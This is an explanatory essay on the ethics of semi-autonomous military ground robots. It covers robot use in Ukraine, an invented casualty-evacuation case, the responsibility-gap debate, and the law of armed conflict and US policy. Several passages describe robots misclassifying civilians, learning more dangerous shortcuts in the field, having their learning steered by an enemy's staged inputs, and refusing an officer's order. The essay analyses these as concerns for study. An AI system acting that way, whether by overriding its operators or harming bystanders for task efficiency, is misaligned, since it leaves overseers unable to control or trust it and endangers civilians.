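# The ethics of autonomous robots in tactical military operations and the role of explainability

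## Soldier-robot teams and the claim made for explanation

Military ground robots are uncrewed vehicles that do dangerous jobs in place of Soldiers (the US Army capitalises the word), such as looking for mines, carrying ammunition or bringing back the wounded. Some move only when an operator steers them by radio, while others can plan a route, recognise objects or follow a spoken order with little help. A Soldier-robot team consists of people and at least one partly autonomous robot who share a task in a small military unit.

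Soldier-robot teams raise ethical questions beyond the use of weapons. A robot carrying a stretcher can also make a bad decision, and people will then want to know why it did so and who is accountable. In 2021, researchers at the US Army's laboratory argued on ethical grounds that robots in these teams must be able to explain their decisions.

### What the robots do

Remotely controlled robots have saved many Soldiers' lives in bomb disposal. Current plans go much further. The U.S. Army's *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview*, a February 2026 briefing, lists robot scouts that clear routes and find mines and ambushes, robots that breach obstacles, and autonomous supply convoys. The scouts are also meant to identify targets and pass the data on for immediate attack by the unit's own artillery and by loitering munitions, which circle until they have a target. An unarmed robot's mistake may therefore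 still lead to someone's death.

Ukraine now uses ground robots for such work in large numbers. Russian drones have closed the zone near the front to ordinary vehicles, so robots make the supply runs. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026), the Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January. Infobae's *Los drones terrestres ucranianos cumplieron en octubre 31.398 misiones en la guerra* (2026) carried a ministry statement describing all of these as logistics and evacuation missions. The growth is clear, but the count comes from a scheme in which units earn points for successful missions and spend them on equipment, so it does not show how often the robots fail.

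*Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that a robot carried a wounded Ukrainian guardsman 14 km to safer ground in autumn 2026. He needed more than a litre of blood at his position before he could travel. In the Kharkiv region, a robot called Gimli sank into mud in an open field with a casualty aboard, and a second robot had to pull it out. The operation, run by an operator and a navigator under a squad leader's command, took over six hours (UA.News, *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*). *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026) described Russian drone and artillery attacks on robots sent to fetch the wounded.

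Armed robots account for the smaller share of military robot use. TRADOC G-2's *Red Diamond* (2025), a US Army intelligence publication, describes an uncrewed assault near Hlyboke in December 2024 in which a Ukrainian brigade used flying drones, explosive one-way robots and armed ground robots. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, published by the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, puts the number of robot assaults in the dozens and describes the turreted machines as remotely operated. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported that a later attempt with 28 armed robots failed against Russian drones. American units have so far tried similar operations in exercises. In one exercise covered by Breaking Defense's *Land Warfare* (2026), two ground robots brought up remotely detonated charges to open a path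 through mined wire before the infantry went in.

### Degrees of control

Under remote control, a person makes the decisions and the robot carries them out and sends back pictures. Under supervised autonomy, the robot does parts of the task by itself, such as finding its way round a ditch, while a person sets the goal, watches, and can approve or stop what it does. A fully autonomous robot makes all the decisions within its task once somebody has sent it out. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, make a similar distinction between systems that make all their own decisions and systems that need human input at certain points. They also distinguish autonomy from traditional automation, which follows prewritten rules and copes poorly with situations the rules don't cover.

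These labels fit a robot at a given moment better than they fit a model of robot. In *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, written at the Army Research Laboratory, Young and Kott (2016) describe a small tracked robot whose behaviours range from remote driving to following waypoints while avoiding obstacles. They also say that small robots in cities and mountains must be able to act alone if the radio link fails. So a robot may start a mission under an operator's control and finish it under its own because a wall or a jammer blocked the link.

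Most ground robots in Ukraine are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by two retired US Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, summarised in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). They expect armies to move from operating single robots to supervising several, and eventually to commanding whole autonomous formations, because a brigade cannot spare a Soldier for every vehicle.

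The US Army is testing the middle of that range. A squad-sized unit has run ten FireAnts, 27-kilogram vehicles for scouting, jamming or attack, with human operators directing the group, according to El Español's *EEUU ensaya el blindado del futuro* (2026). In a two-week simulation that Military Times also describes, 13 soldiers handled a mixed group of crewed and robotic vehicles and aircraft, and their reported workload held steady as the missions grew more complex. The workload result is encouraging, but it does not show that a brigade's robots could manoeuvre by themselves in a war.

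The degree of control determines whom to ask for an explanation. If a remotely driven robot takes a casualty down the wrong road, the operator can say why because they chose the road. If the robot chose the road itself, the operator may know no more about the reason than anyone else.

### What makes an environment tactical

Hagos and colleagues define tactical operations as those that pursue short-term objectives in a limited area and time, through rapid decisions in changing situations. The tactical environment is the place and conditions in which small units carry out these operations, including danger, haste, deception, unfamiliar objects and unreliable communications. A robot in a contested village lacks a good map and faces people trying to deceive it, whereas a warehouse robot may have neither problem.

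Young and Kott work through a case in which a platoon clears a building and leaves a few small robots and sensors to guard it. The robots need to model the rooms, doors and windows, often without satellite positioning. They also have to tell enemies from friendly troops and non-combatants, using sensors light enough for a small machine, while an intelligent opponent looks for ways to deceive them. Some of the hardware in the survey is now old (one compact laser scanner lost performance in bright sun), but the language problem they describe is less dated. A human controller may tell the robots to watch "a shed in the back", but their map may contain only shapes, none marked as a shed, or they may not have built a map yet when the order comes.

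Felix Gervits, a researcher at the Army Research Laboratory, made a similar point in the laboratory's *Army research advances Soldier-robot dialogue for more effective teaming* (2021). He said that tactical environments involve much novelty and uncertainty, so a robot will naturally encounter objects and places it does not recognise. Collecting more training data is a poor remedy because data from Army tasks is costly and will always miss some cases. A robot can also mishear an order over background noise, and Soldiers do not always speak formally. Task & Purpose described an Army dialogue system meant to handle instructions however informal or crass.

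At a demonstration day in August 2026, the laboratory showed robots that take orders in ordinary language, interpret the operator's intent and share maps with labelled contents, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*. A labelled map lets the robot match "the shed" to a location, but it also makes a new error possible, because the robot may attach the label to the wrong building.

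Here, partial understanding means that a robot's picture of the scene, or its grasp of what people tell it or what the task is for, is incomplete or wrong. A wrong picture is often more worrying than an incomplete one, because the robot may detect a gap and stop, but it can treat a wrong picture as complete.

### The Army's claim

Army Research Laboratory's *Army research enables robots to learn new concepts* (9 September 2021) announced a robot that learns new words, objects and actions by asking Soldiers clarifying questions. The work was done jointly with Tufts University and the Naval Research Laboratory. The evidence was a proof of concept in a virtual environment, where a robot learned through dialogue to help organise tools.

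Gervits contrasted the method with commercial AI systems that cannot explain their decisions. He said his own approach was "inherently explainable" because the robot generates its questions from a representation of what it knows and does not know. He added that the underlying software architecture can also produce explanations of its decision-making. He called such explainability "critical for tactical environments, which are fraught with potential ethical concerns".

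He did not name the concerns, and the announcement does not show how an explanation would address them. It lists reconnaissance, search and rescue, transport and maintenance as uses and does not mention weapons, so he may not have had wrongful killing in mind. A press release about a prototype may not be the place for a full moral argument, but the claim still needs the missing steps because armies may build and buy robots based on it.

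*Army researchers create pioneering approach to conversational artificial intelligence* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, April 2021) gave an earlier and somewhat different version of the claim. It reported Gervits's work on a program that classifies spoken commands. The advantage was that people could analyse why the system had behaved as it did, which Gervits called critical because ethical concerns demand greater transparency in military systems. This benefits people who have the time and skill to do the analysis. In the September version, the robot is meant to explain its own behaviour, and a system might well be able to do that without being open to analysis, or the reverse.

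A question also differs from an explanation. If a robot asks "What color is it?", the Soldier learns, before any harm is done, that the robot has not identified the object and that color might help. This is useful, but it reveals only a gap that the robot has registered. A robot that has confidently mistaken an inhabited house for an empty one has no reason to ask. Gervits also acknowledged in the July announcement that too many questions can frustrate or disrupt the team, and the researchers aim for as few as necessary.

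### An invented case

The following case is invented. A squad's medic judges that a wounded Soldier must reach the casualty collection point, two kilometres away, within the hour. The squad straps him to an unarmed ground robot that works under supervised autonomy, meaning that it plans its own route but the squad leader can stop or redirect it as long as the radio link holds. The order is to get him there and keep clear of the farm.

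The robot's map shows no farm, only a walled compound that the robot has labelled unoccupied with 70 per cent confidence. The route through the yard is fifteen minutes shorter than the track around it, and the track is exposed to enemy drones. The squad leader said "farm" because a patrol had seen smoke from a chimney there that morning. A family may be living there, or enemy troops may be using it. Driving in may draw fire onto the family or deliver the casualty to the enemy, but he may die on the way if the robot takes the track. The radio link is failing as the robot nears the gate.

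### What the terms mean

Explainability is a system's capacity to give people an understandable account of why it did something or proposes to do it. The robot is explainable to some degree if it can report that it chose the yard because it had classified the compound as unoccupied and the route was shortest. From here on, transparency means the display of the robot's goals, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty during the task, which is a narrower sense than in the April statement. For example, the squad leader's tablet might show the planned route with the label "unoccupied" and the 70 per cent beside it.

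People often want a contrastive explanation, which compares the chosen action with an alternative, as when they ask, "Why the yard and not the track?" They may also want a justification, which explains the action by the rules or values it was meant to satisfy. "The yard was shortest" gives a cause, while "His need for surgery outweighed a small risk to anyone inside" offers a justification. A listener can accept that the yard was shortest and still find the justification deeply wrong.

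Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the action. If the route planner only minimised distance, an explanation that cited the casualty's need for surgery would have low fidelity, even if it sounded humane, because that need played no part in the choice.

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or institution to answer for an outcome and bear the consequences. It draws on moral and legal responsibility, which do not always fall on the same person. Moral responsibility depends on whether somebody deserves blame, given what they knew or should have known, what they could control and what excuse they had. Legal responsibility is what a body of law assigns to a person, an army or a state under its own tests and rules of proof. The squad leader might deserve no blame if he or she relied on the robot in good faith, but the state might still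 owe the family compensation. An officer who privately doubted the robot but broke no rule in sending it might deserve moral blame without being legally liable. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed.

### When the explanation comes, and who receives it

An explanation before the action can change what happens. If the robot reports at the gate that it plans to cross a compound it has assessed as empty, the squad leader can reply that this is the farm. But the message has to arrive while the link still works, and someone has to be free to read it. Young and Kott observe that the controller of a small robot team will most likely be a Soldier on foot who is still fighting as part of the platoon. An explanation during the action has the same limits and even less time. After the action there is time to explain, but it is too late to help the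 casualty or the family. The explanation can only improve the next mission or help settle who is accountable for this one.

The listeners also need different information. The medic only needs to know where the robot is going, the robot's confidence in its route, and whether to send someone after it. A commander deciding whether to use the other robots that night has to judge whether the mistake is likely to recur and whether the order itself was at fault. The engineer needs the camera images, the scores for each possible label, and the software version, which would mean little to the medic.

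An investigator needs much of the engineer's material and a record of who gave the order, who approved the robot for this use and what warnings they had received. The investigator also has the most reason to care about fidelity, because people's careers or liberty may depend on the findings. If the robot has stored only the short message it sent to the squad leader's tablet, the investigator has no way to check that message's account of the decision.

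## Ethical concerns about robots that act on partial understanding

Philosophers who write about military robots have mostly considered weapons, although most military robots are unarmed. *Towards Responsible Autonomy* (Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal, 2019) estimated that 14 per cent of the roughly 500 known robotic and autonomous systems in military use had a lethal offensive role. The estimate is several years old, but armed robots are still a minority of the ground robots in Ukraine. Many of the arguments against armed robots also apply to a robot that carries a stretcher, though not always with the same force.

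### Misrecognition

A soldier deciding whether to shoot has to tell fighters from civilians, and dangerous fighters from those who are wounded or surrendering. The decision can depend on judging a person's intent, since someone running towards a patrol may be attacking it or fleeing from something else. Critics of armed robots argue that a machine's sensors and software pick up too little of this context, that it will wrongly kill people as a result, and that nobody should therefore leave the decision to it. Sharkey (2019), a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, complained that armies would hand such decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid".

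*Robots in War* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2009), a survey of ethical issues funded by the US Navy, describes a robot that enters a building known to harbour terrorists just as a girl chasing a ball runs towards the robot. To hold its fire, the robot has to recognise that she is playing.

The law of war also requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Lin and colleagues ask whether a robot should hold back when it expects more civilian deaths than enemy deaths, or even when it expects half as many, and whether killing one senior enemy could justify the deaths of five civilians. A robot may need an exact number to make this judgement, and nobody has agreed on one. Soldiers have no number either, but they can explain their judgement in a particular case, and other people can dispute their reasons.

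The best-known reply comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. As Lin and colleagues report it, a military robot has to behave better than Soldiers do, particularly by committing fewer war crimes, but it doesn't have to be infallible. Soldiers overreact because they are afraid, exhausted or angry about a friend's death. A robot has none of these feelings and no instinct of self-preservation, so it can wait when a frightened Soldier might shoot the girl.

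Lin and colleagues support the low opinion of human conduct with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of Soldiers and Marines reported mistreating a non-combatant when it wasn't necessary, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour. Nearly a third had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite their training.

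Arkin's reply is a good answer to people who demand perfection from robots while tolerating much less from humans. But the survey asked about mistreatment and attitudes, and a Soldier who beats a prisoner has usually not mistaken him for a fighter. Removing anger eliminates one cause of wrongful killing but does not reduce misrecognition. A robot without anger will still shoot the running girl if it has classified her as an attacker. Every robot with the same software may also repeat that mistake, whereas ten Soldiers are unlikely to make the identical error. Judging whether robots would do better overall requires comparing them with Soldiers under the same conditions, which a survey of Soldiers alone cannot do.

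An unarmed robot must still classify its surroundings, even though it does not choose targets. The casualty robot in the invented case has labelled an inhabited farm as unoccupied. Arkin's reply helps less here, because stretcher-bearers seldom act wrongly out of rage. Waiting is also less safe. An armed robot that is unsure can usually protect civilians by holding its fire, but the casualty may die if his robot stops at the gate to avoid a mistake.

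In principle, an explanation given before the robot acts could allow a person to correct a misrecognition. For example, the squad leader could correct the label "unoccupied" if it appeared in time. This works only if the explanation shows the error and the person reading it knows enough to recognize it.

### Learning after deployment

Soldiers could correct many such mistakes if the robot learned from them during the mission. But learning changes the robot, and the Army has tested only the earlier version. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains that developers can test a static weapon system in known scenarios, measure its weaknesses and tell commanders how far to rely on it. If the system keeps updating itself in combat, that assessment describes the system as it was before the updates. Lin and colleagues add that nobody can predict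 with reasonable certainty what a robot will learn, because designers who could do so would program it in from the start.

An enemy can influence what an adaptive robot learns. Homeland Security Newswire mentions camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what such a robot observes. For instance, an enemy might send harmless vans past a guard robot every morning until it stops reporting vans. None of the recent attacks in Ukraine that the article describes involved a weapon that had learned on the battlefield, so the concern is still about a likely future development.

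One answer is that a robot that cannot learn is dangerous too, because it will keep making the same mistake about an unfamiliar object. Armies also accept that Soldiers change with experience after their training. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, thinks that giving up learning machines is unrealistic, but he does not think the errors will go away. A machine that learns by trial and error must make some errors to learn, and if it learns during use, it makes them during use.

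Most of his examples are unarmed robots. In one, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Galloping makes the robot better at the task its makers set but more dangerous to people nearby. A military carrier robot could similarly learn that cutting through farmyards saves time.

How a robot stores what it learns affects how easily people can find its mistakes. Matthias contrasts systems that keep their knowledge as explicit rules and symbols, which people can inspect and correct, with neural networks, whose knowledge he says we can only infer by testing their behaviour. If a Soldier teaches a robot that "the farm" is the walled compound, and the robot stores this as a separate entry, somebody can later read and delete it. If the robot instead learned by adjusting thousands of numbers after each journey, there may be no such entry.

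An explanation could therefore reduce the problems caused by learning but not remove them. If a carrier reports that "earlier routes through yards were faster", an engineer can discover a habit that its testers never saw and decide whether to reset it. But the robot may accurately explain how it learned something false, for example from an experience that an enemy staged. The army would still need to limit what the robot may learn in the field, check it again after changes and keep a way to switch the learning off, much as Homeland Security Newswire recommends.

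### The responsibility gap

Learning also makes it harder to say who is to blame. Matthias starts from the view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do, so the operator has control and is responsible as long as the machine behaves as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

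This arrangement fails for a learning machine because its behaviour depends on what it encounters after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer cannot foresee those encounters, and the operator cannot learn from a manual how the machine will respond to them. Neither has enough control to be blamed fairly, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. Matthias expects this responsibility gap to grow as such machines become more common.

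He compares two accidents on Mars. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle into a hole because a sandstorm hides the hole and radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. In the second, the vehicle steers itself. It has stored pictures of ground it crossed earlier, with estimates of how easy the crossing was, and it drives into the hole relying on these records. The technician did not command this, and the programmer can say the method was sound and correctly implemented.

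The second accident isn't obviously worse than the first, since Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. He is presumably concerned that such cases will become common, and that people will find it harder to accept a death as bad luck when a machine selected the action that caused it.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, uses a similar gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft controlled by advanced AI that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers after recognizing that they have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

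The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Sparrow accepts that a commanding officer is responsible for weapons that are merely unpredictable, just as an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a choice they did not control. Nobody can punish the machine itself unless it can suffer in a way that would move us as a person's suffering does.

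The argument also depends on the premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Sparrow thinks we owe even our enemies this accountability, and that we treat them like vermin if we deny it to them. Their relatives are entitled to know why they died, including who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. He admits that every war includes deaths for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to a weapon whose nature makes such deaths typical.

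Sparrow did not think the weapons of 2007 had reached this point, and he accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expected the speed of combat and weak radio links to push armies to drop this requirement. Even human approval may not avoid the problem if the person relies on a machine's description of the target. Unarmed robots can therefore raise the same problem. If a scout robot labels a vehicle as hostile, the Soldier who fires on it may have no other information.

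### Replies to the gap

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that handing a decision to a nearly autonomous robot relieves its commanders of responsibility. Sparrow had compared such robots to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to bear responsibility. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, is clearly responsible for the killings by its child soldiers, together with the adults who helped to arm and lead them. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who cannot use it competently, as when someone gives a learner driver the keys and stays at home. Officers and politicians who send out a robot with known weaknesses have accepted the risk in the same way.

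This reply is convincing where the harm was likely, but less so where the robot has passed demanding tests and then fails in a way nobody could reasonably have expected, since sending it was not negligent. Simpson and Müller concede much of this. They describe a bridge that meets its required standard and collapses in rainfall expected once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame, because a stronger bridge would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, the seller of a malaria drug known to cause some hallucinations may be responsible for them without being blameworthy.

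They call this a "blameworthiness gap" and think robots in war will create it too. In their view, the moral question then becomes whether the robot is reliable enough and whether the risk is fair to the people who bear it. The family in the compound would bear some of the risk from the casualty robot and get none of the benefit.

A different reply is that several people can be responsible for the same harm. Chavannes and Arkhipov-Goyal recommend a culture of shared accountability among everyone involved in a system's life, from design to use. This is sensible if each person has a definite duty, but otherwise everyone can blame someone else. Homeland Security Newswire attributes the accountability gap partly to the number of parties involved: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. An army could stipulate that the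 commanding officer is responsible, as Lin and colleagues observe, but the fault might lie with a manufacturer or procurement officer who allowed inadequate testing.

Large organisations caused harm without an obvious culprit long before learning machines existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to ascribe responsibility when something goes wrong. For failures due to bad testing, poor training or unclear orders, the responsibility gap with robots is probably no worse than in other collective action, because an inquiry can ask what each person knew and decided. This comparison is less persuasive for a habit that a robot acquired by itself, because there may be no human decision to find.

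Philosophers still disagree. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* replies to Sparrow that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz considers the responsibility gap unresolved and warns that a lawful system may still be unethical. The replies seem to shrink the gap considerably, leaving the case in which everyone took reasonable care and the robot still did something terrible. An army can accept a duty to investigate and compensate in that case, so there can be accountability without blame. Sparrow would probably find this inadequate for a war crime.

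An explanation could narrow the responsibility gap by giving people more knowledge and control. If the robot announces its route through the yard while the squad leader can still stop it, the leader shares responsibility for what follows, though this is hardly fair if the leader had only three seconds to read the message under fire. An explanation after the event may help relatives understand why someone died, and it may expose a careless decision, but it cannot make someone who took proper care blameworthy.

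### Tracing responsibility in a supply convoy

Three years before the Army's laboratory made its claim about explainability, its researchers examined a case involving an unarmed robot. In *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018) first argue that the robot is not a moral agent. They cite the view that a responsible agent must be open to demands for justification. They allow that software might enable a robot to justify its actions, but argue that it would still not care about right and wrong. They imagine a man called John who understands right and wrong but cannot care about anything. Other people would have reason to worry about John even if he had always behaved well, and punishment might change his behavior without making him care about what he had done.

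It may also be unclear which robot to blame. The machine an investigator examines may be an exact copy of the one that did the harm, may now run newer software, or may share its decision-making with a network of other computers. If St Amant and colleagues are right, a robot's ability to explain itself well does not relieve anyone of responsibility.

In one scenario, a convoy carries supplies from Kuwait to bases in Iraq. A truck with a human driver leads each group of four or five driverless trucks. Insurgents are known to cut into convoys, cause an accident and attack once the trucks have halted, so the convoy should stop only in an emergency. In a small town, a young man steps out between the trucks. He may be crossing the road or setting up an ambush, which leaves about two seconds to decide whether to stop.

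St Amant and colleagues analyse a version in which a driverless truck detects the man, hits him, brakes and reports the event to the lead driver and the commander. The truck detects no gunfire, and the lead driver goes back to help. They trace responsibility to people in three roles: command (planning and carrying out the operation), technical (building or verifying the robot) and protocol (designing the procedures and training for working with it). People in these roles are responsible if they could have foreseen the moral implications of the robot's behaviour and could have considered an alternative that avoided the harm.

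Who is responsible therefore depends on the circumstances. If a sudden dust storm had prevented the truck from detecting the man, nobody would be responsible. If the truck had failed to detect him in ordinary conditions, the people who set up the operation would be responsible. The designers would share responsibility if they had not told the commander about the sensors' limits. Under this method, people are not blamed for what they could neither foresee nor change, which is part of what Matthias and Sparrow want. Someone is still responsible, however, in many cases that might at first look like responsibility gaps.

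St Amant and colleagues do not discuss why the truck hit a man it had already detected, though the reason would affect which people an investigation focused on. The truck may have been too close to stop, in which case an investigator would ask about the convoy's speed and spacing. Or the software may have treated him as a likely attacker because of the order to keep moving, in which case the investigator would examine the commander's order and how programmers had coded it.

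Explanations help accountability most in cases like this. A record of how the truck classified the man and when it began to brake would help the investigator choose between the two accounts. St Amant and colleagues cite Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's proposal for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor data, movements and internal state, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. They acknowledge that their analysis is groundwork. They did it by hand, it leaves out the harder version in which insurgents attack, and it does not determine whether any particular person is accountable, which would require weighing evidence and deciding which rules mattered most.

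### Effects on the team

The convoy driver may feel guilty about the young man whatever the inquiry decides. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) discusses this as moral injury, damage to a person's conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate their moral beliefs. Some writers expect autonomous weapons to reduce moral injury because fewer people would have to kill. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks people may instead become morally enmeshed with the machines they work with and feel responsible for what those machines do.

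He compares them to a company commander who feels burdened by a Marine's crime despite not having ordered it. He also borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful truck driver hits a child who darts into the road. We would not blame the driver, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no regret.

Alexander presents the argument from regret as a theoretical exploration. His closest data come from a study in which crews of remotely piloted aircraft had about the same rates of mental health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft. This is evidence against the idea that distance protects people, but it is less relevant to robots that make their own choices, because the drone crews decided to fire. The argument also applies to robots without weapons. A medic who straps a casualty to a robot could be just as vulnerable to regret if the robot takes the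 casualty to the enemy. An explanation of the robot's behavior might relieve the medic by showing that nobody could have known, or it might reveal a warning that the medic missed.

Soldiers also become attached to robots. Alexander cites reports that bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their unarmed robots, held something like funerals for destroyed ones and asked for the same machine back after repairs. This attachment is harmless until it leads someone to take a risk, and on rare occasions soldiers endangered themselves to protect a robot that the army had bought to keep people out of danger.

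Misplaced reliance may be the more common danger. A squad may stop checking the carrier's route after twenty good journeys, or refuse to use it for a casualty who needs it after seeing a single bad failure. The aim is trust calibration, a match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. St Amant and colleagues mention drivers of partly autonomous cars who stop watching the road, and attribute this partly to ignorance of the car's limits. An explanation that makes a robot's limits plain could in principle help, whether or not the robot is armed.

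Concerns about recording are harder to address with explanation, because good explanations may require more recording. Lin and colleagues suggest that a robot's cameras could discourage atrocities and report any that occur. They also worry that Soldiers who know they are being watched may trust the robot and each other less, and may hesitate to support a comrade even when they would be justified in doing so. An ethical black box would have a similar effect. The sensor data that shows why the casualty robot entered the yard may also show what the squad did there, so an army would need rules about who can see the recordings and for what purpose.

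A robot may also refuse an order. Lin and colleagues imagine an officer who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot's sensors detect many children inside, and it refuses because it has been instructed to minimise civilian casualties. The robot may have better information than the officer, or its sensors may be wrong. It is unclear who would be responsible for what happened next. Lin and colleagues also suggest that allowing robots to refuse orders might lead to soldiers being allowed to refuse them in more circumstances.

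An unarmed robot could raise the same difficulty by stopping at the farm gate with a dying man on board. An explanation would help because the officer or the squad leader needs to know what the robot has detected before deciding whether to override it. If the robot refused to continue without giving a reason, they would know only that it had stopped, and might reasonably assume it had broken down.

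## What law and military policy require

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to people whatever their views on who is to blame for a robot's mistakes. It sets out what they must check before an attack, when they must call it off and who may face trial afterwards. These duties fall on states, armed groups and individuals, not on machines. An army therefore needs its robots to provide whatever information its people need to carry out their duties, which may or may not include an explanation.

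### Before an attack

Many of the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Under Article 57, which covers precautions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is protected or the harm would be excessive.

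These tests depend on what people could know and expect at the time. A commander who judged reasonably on the available information has not broken the proportionality rule just because more civilians died than expected. But reading a robot's label may not be enough to verify a target. Suppose a scout robot reports a hostile vehicle with 70 per cent confidence, and the Soldier has two minutes and a working camera feed. The Soldier should check the feed because it is feasible to do so. The protocol requires treating a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no percentage threshold for doubt.

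An explanation could help the Soldier with this check. If the scout adds that it relied on the vehicle's outline and a hot engine, the Soldier may realise that a tractor would look the same. Article 57 doesn't require such an explanation, and a second camera might help more with the check.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, reads the article more strictly. He argues that the law requires a weapon's choices to be fully predictable and explainable in advance, and that those of machine-learning weapons are not. But the article itself requires only feasible checks and a judgement about expected harm. His objection is stronger for a weapon that picks its own targets where nobody can observe it, because the commander may not know what it will attack and so cannot verify the target or stop an attack that is going wrong.

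Article 57 opens by requiring constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, though most of the article concerns attacks. The squad leader in the invented case therefore owes some care to the family in the compound, even though carrying a casualty across a farmyard is not an attack. The 1949 conventions also require armies to collect and care for the wounded. The law thus protects both, but it gives no rule for weighing a fifteen-minute delay for the casualty against a risk to the family.

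### Before an army adopts a weapon

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* reaffirms the principle behind such reviews, that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

The reviewers need evidence of how the weapon will behave, such as test results and a description of its limits. An explanation of a single decision does little to help them unless it reveals a pattern. For example, if a scout robot's explanations show that it often identifies vehicles by the road they are on, the reviewers have found a weakness that its overall accuracy might hide. A robot that learns after the review may need to be reviewed again.

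### Before a court

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires proof of intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or know it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Carelessness is not normally enough. An officer who sends out a scout robot that occasionally mislabels vehicles has probably not committed a war crime when it mislabels one, even if sending it was a poor decision.

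Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks a commander is unlikely to face prosecution if their weapon kills unforeseeably and out of anyone's sight. He gives the example of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 after its operators chose a category of target.

Article 28, on command responsibility, makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but a subordinate must have committed a crime. The article applies to an officer who ignores an operator's deliberate use of a robot against civilians. It does not clearly apply when the robot makes a mistake that no person intended, because the robot cannot have criminal intent.

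If a scout robot's records show that it labelled homes as enemy positions on three earlier missions, and an officer read those records before sending it out again, a prosecutor has evidence of what the officer knew. The records could also clear an officer who had no warning. An army that fears prosecutions may be tempted to keep fewer records, so leaving record-keeping to each unit would be unwise.

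The Hague Convention of 1907 makes a state liable to pay compensation when its forces break the rules of land warfare. The claimant does not have to prove criminal intent, so a state may have to pay even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Somebody must still have broken a rule, so a family harmed by a reasonable mistake may depend on a voluntary payment.

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and it is not a party to the Rome Statute, so neither treaty binds it. The Hague Convention, the 1949 Geneva Conventions and customary law, which includes distinction and proportionality, do bind it. Its armed forces review new weapons under their own policy, and its military courts try its Soldiers. Much of the detail about autonomous systems that applies to an American squad is therefore in the Pentagon's policies.

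### American policy

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The version issued in January 2023 requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They could exercise that judgment by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what kind of object, since the directive does not require a person to approve each target. Most new weapons that select and engage targets without further human action need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

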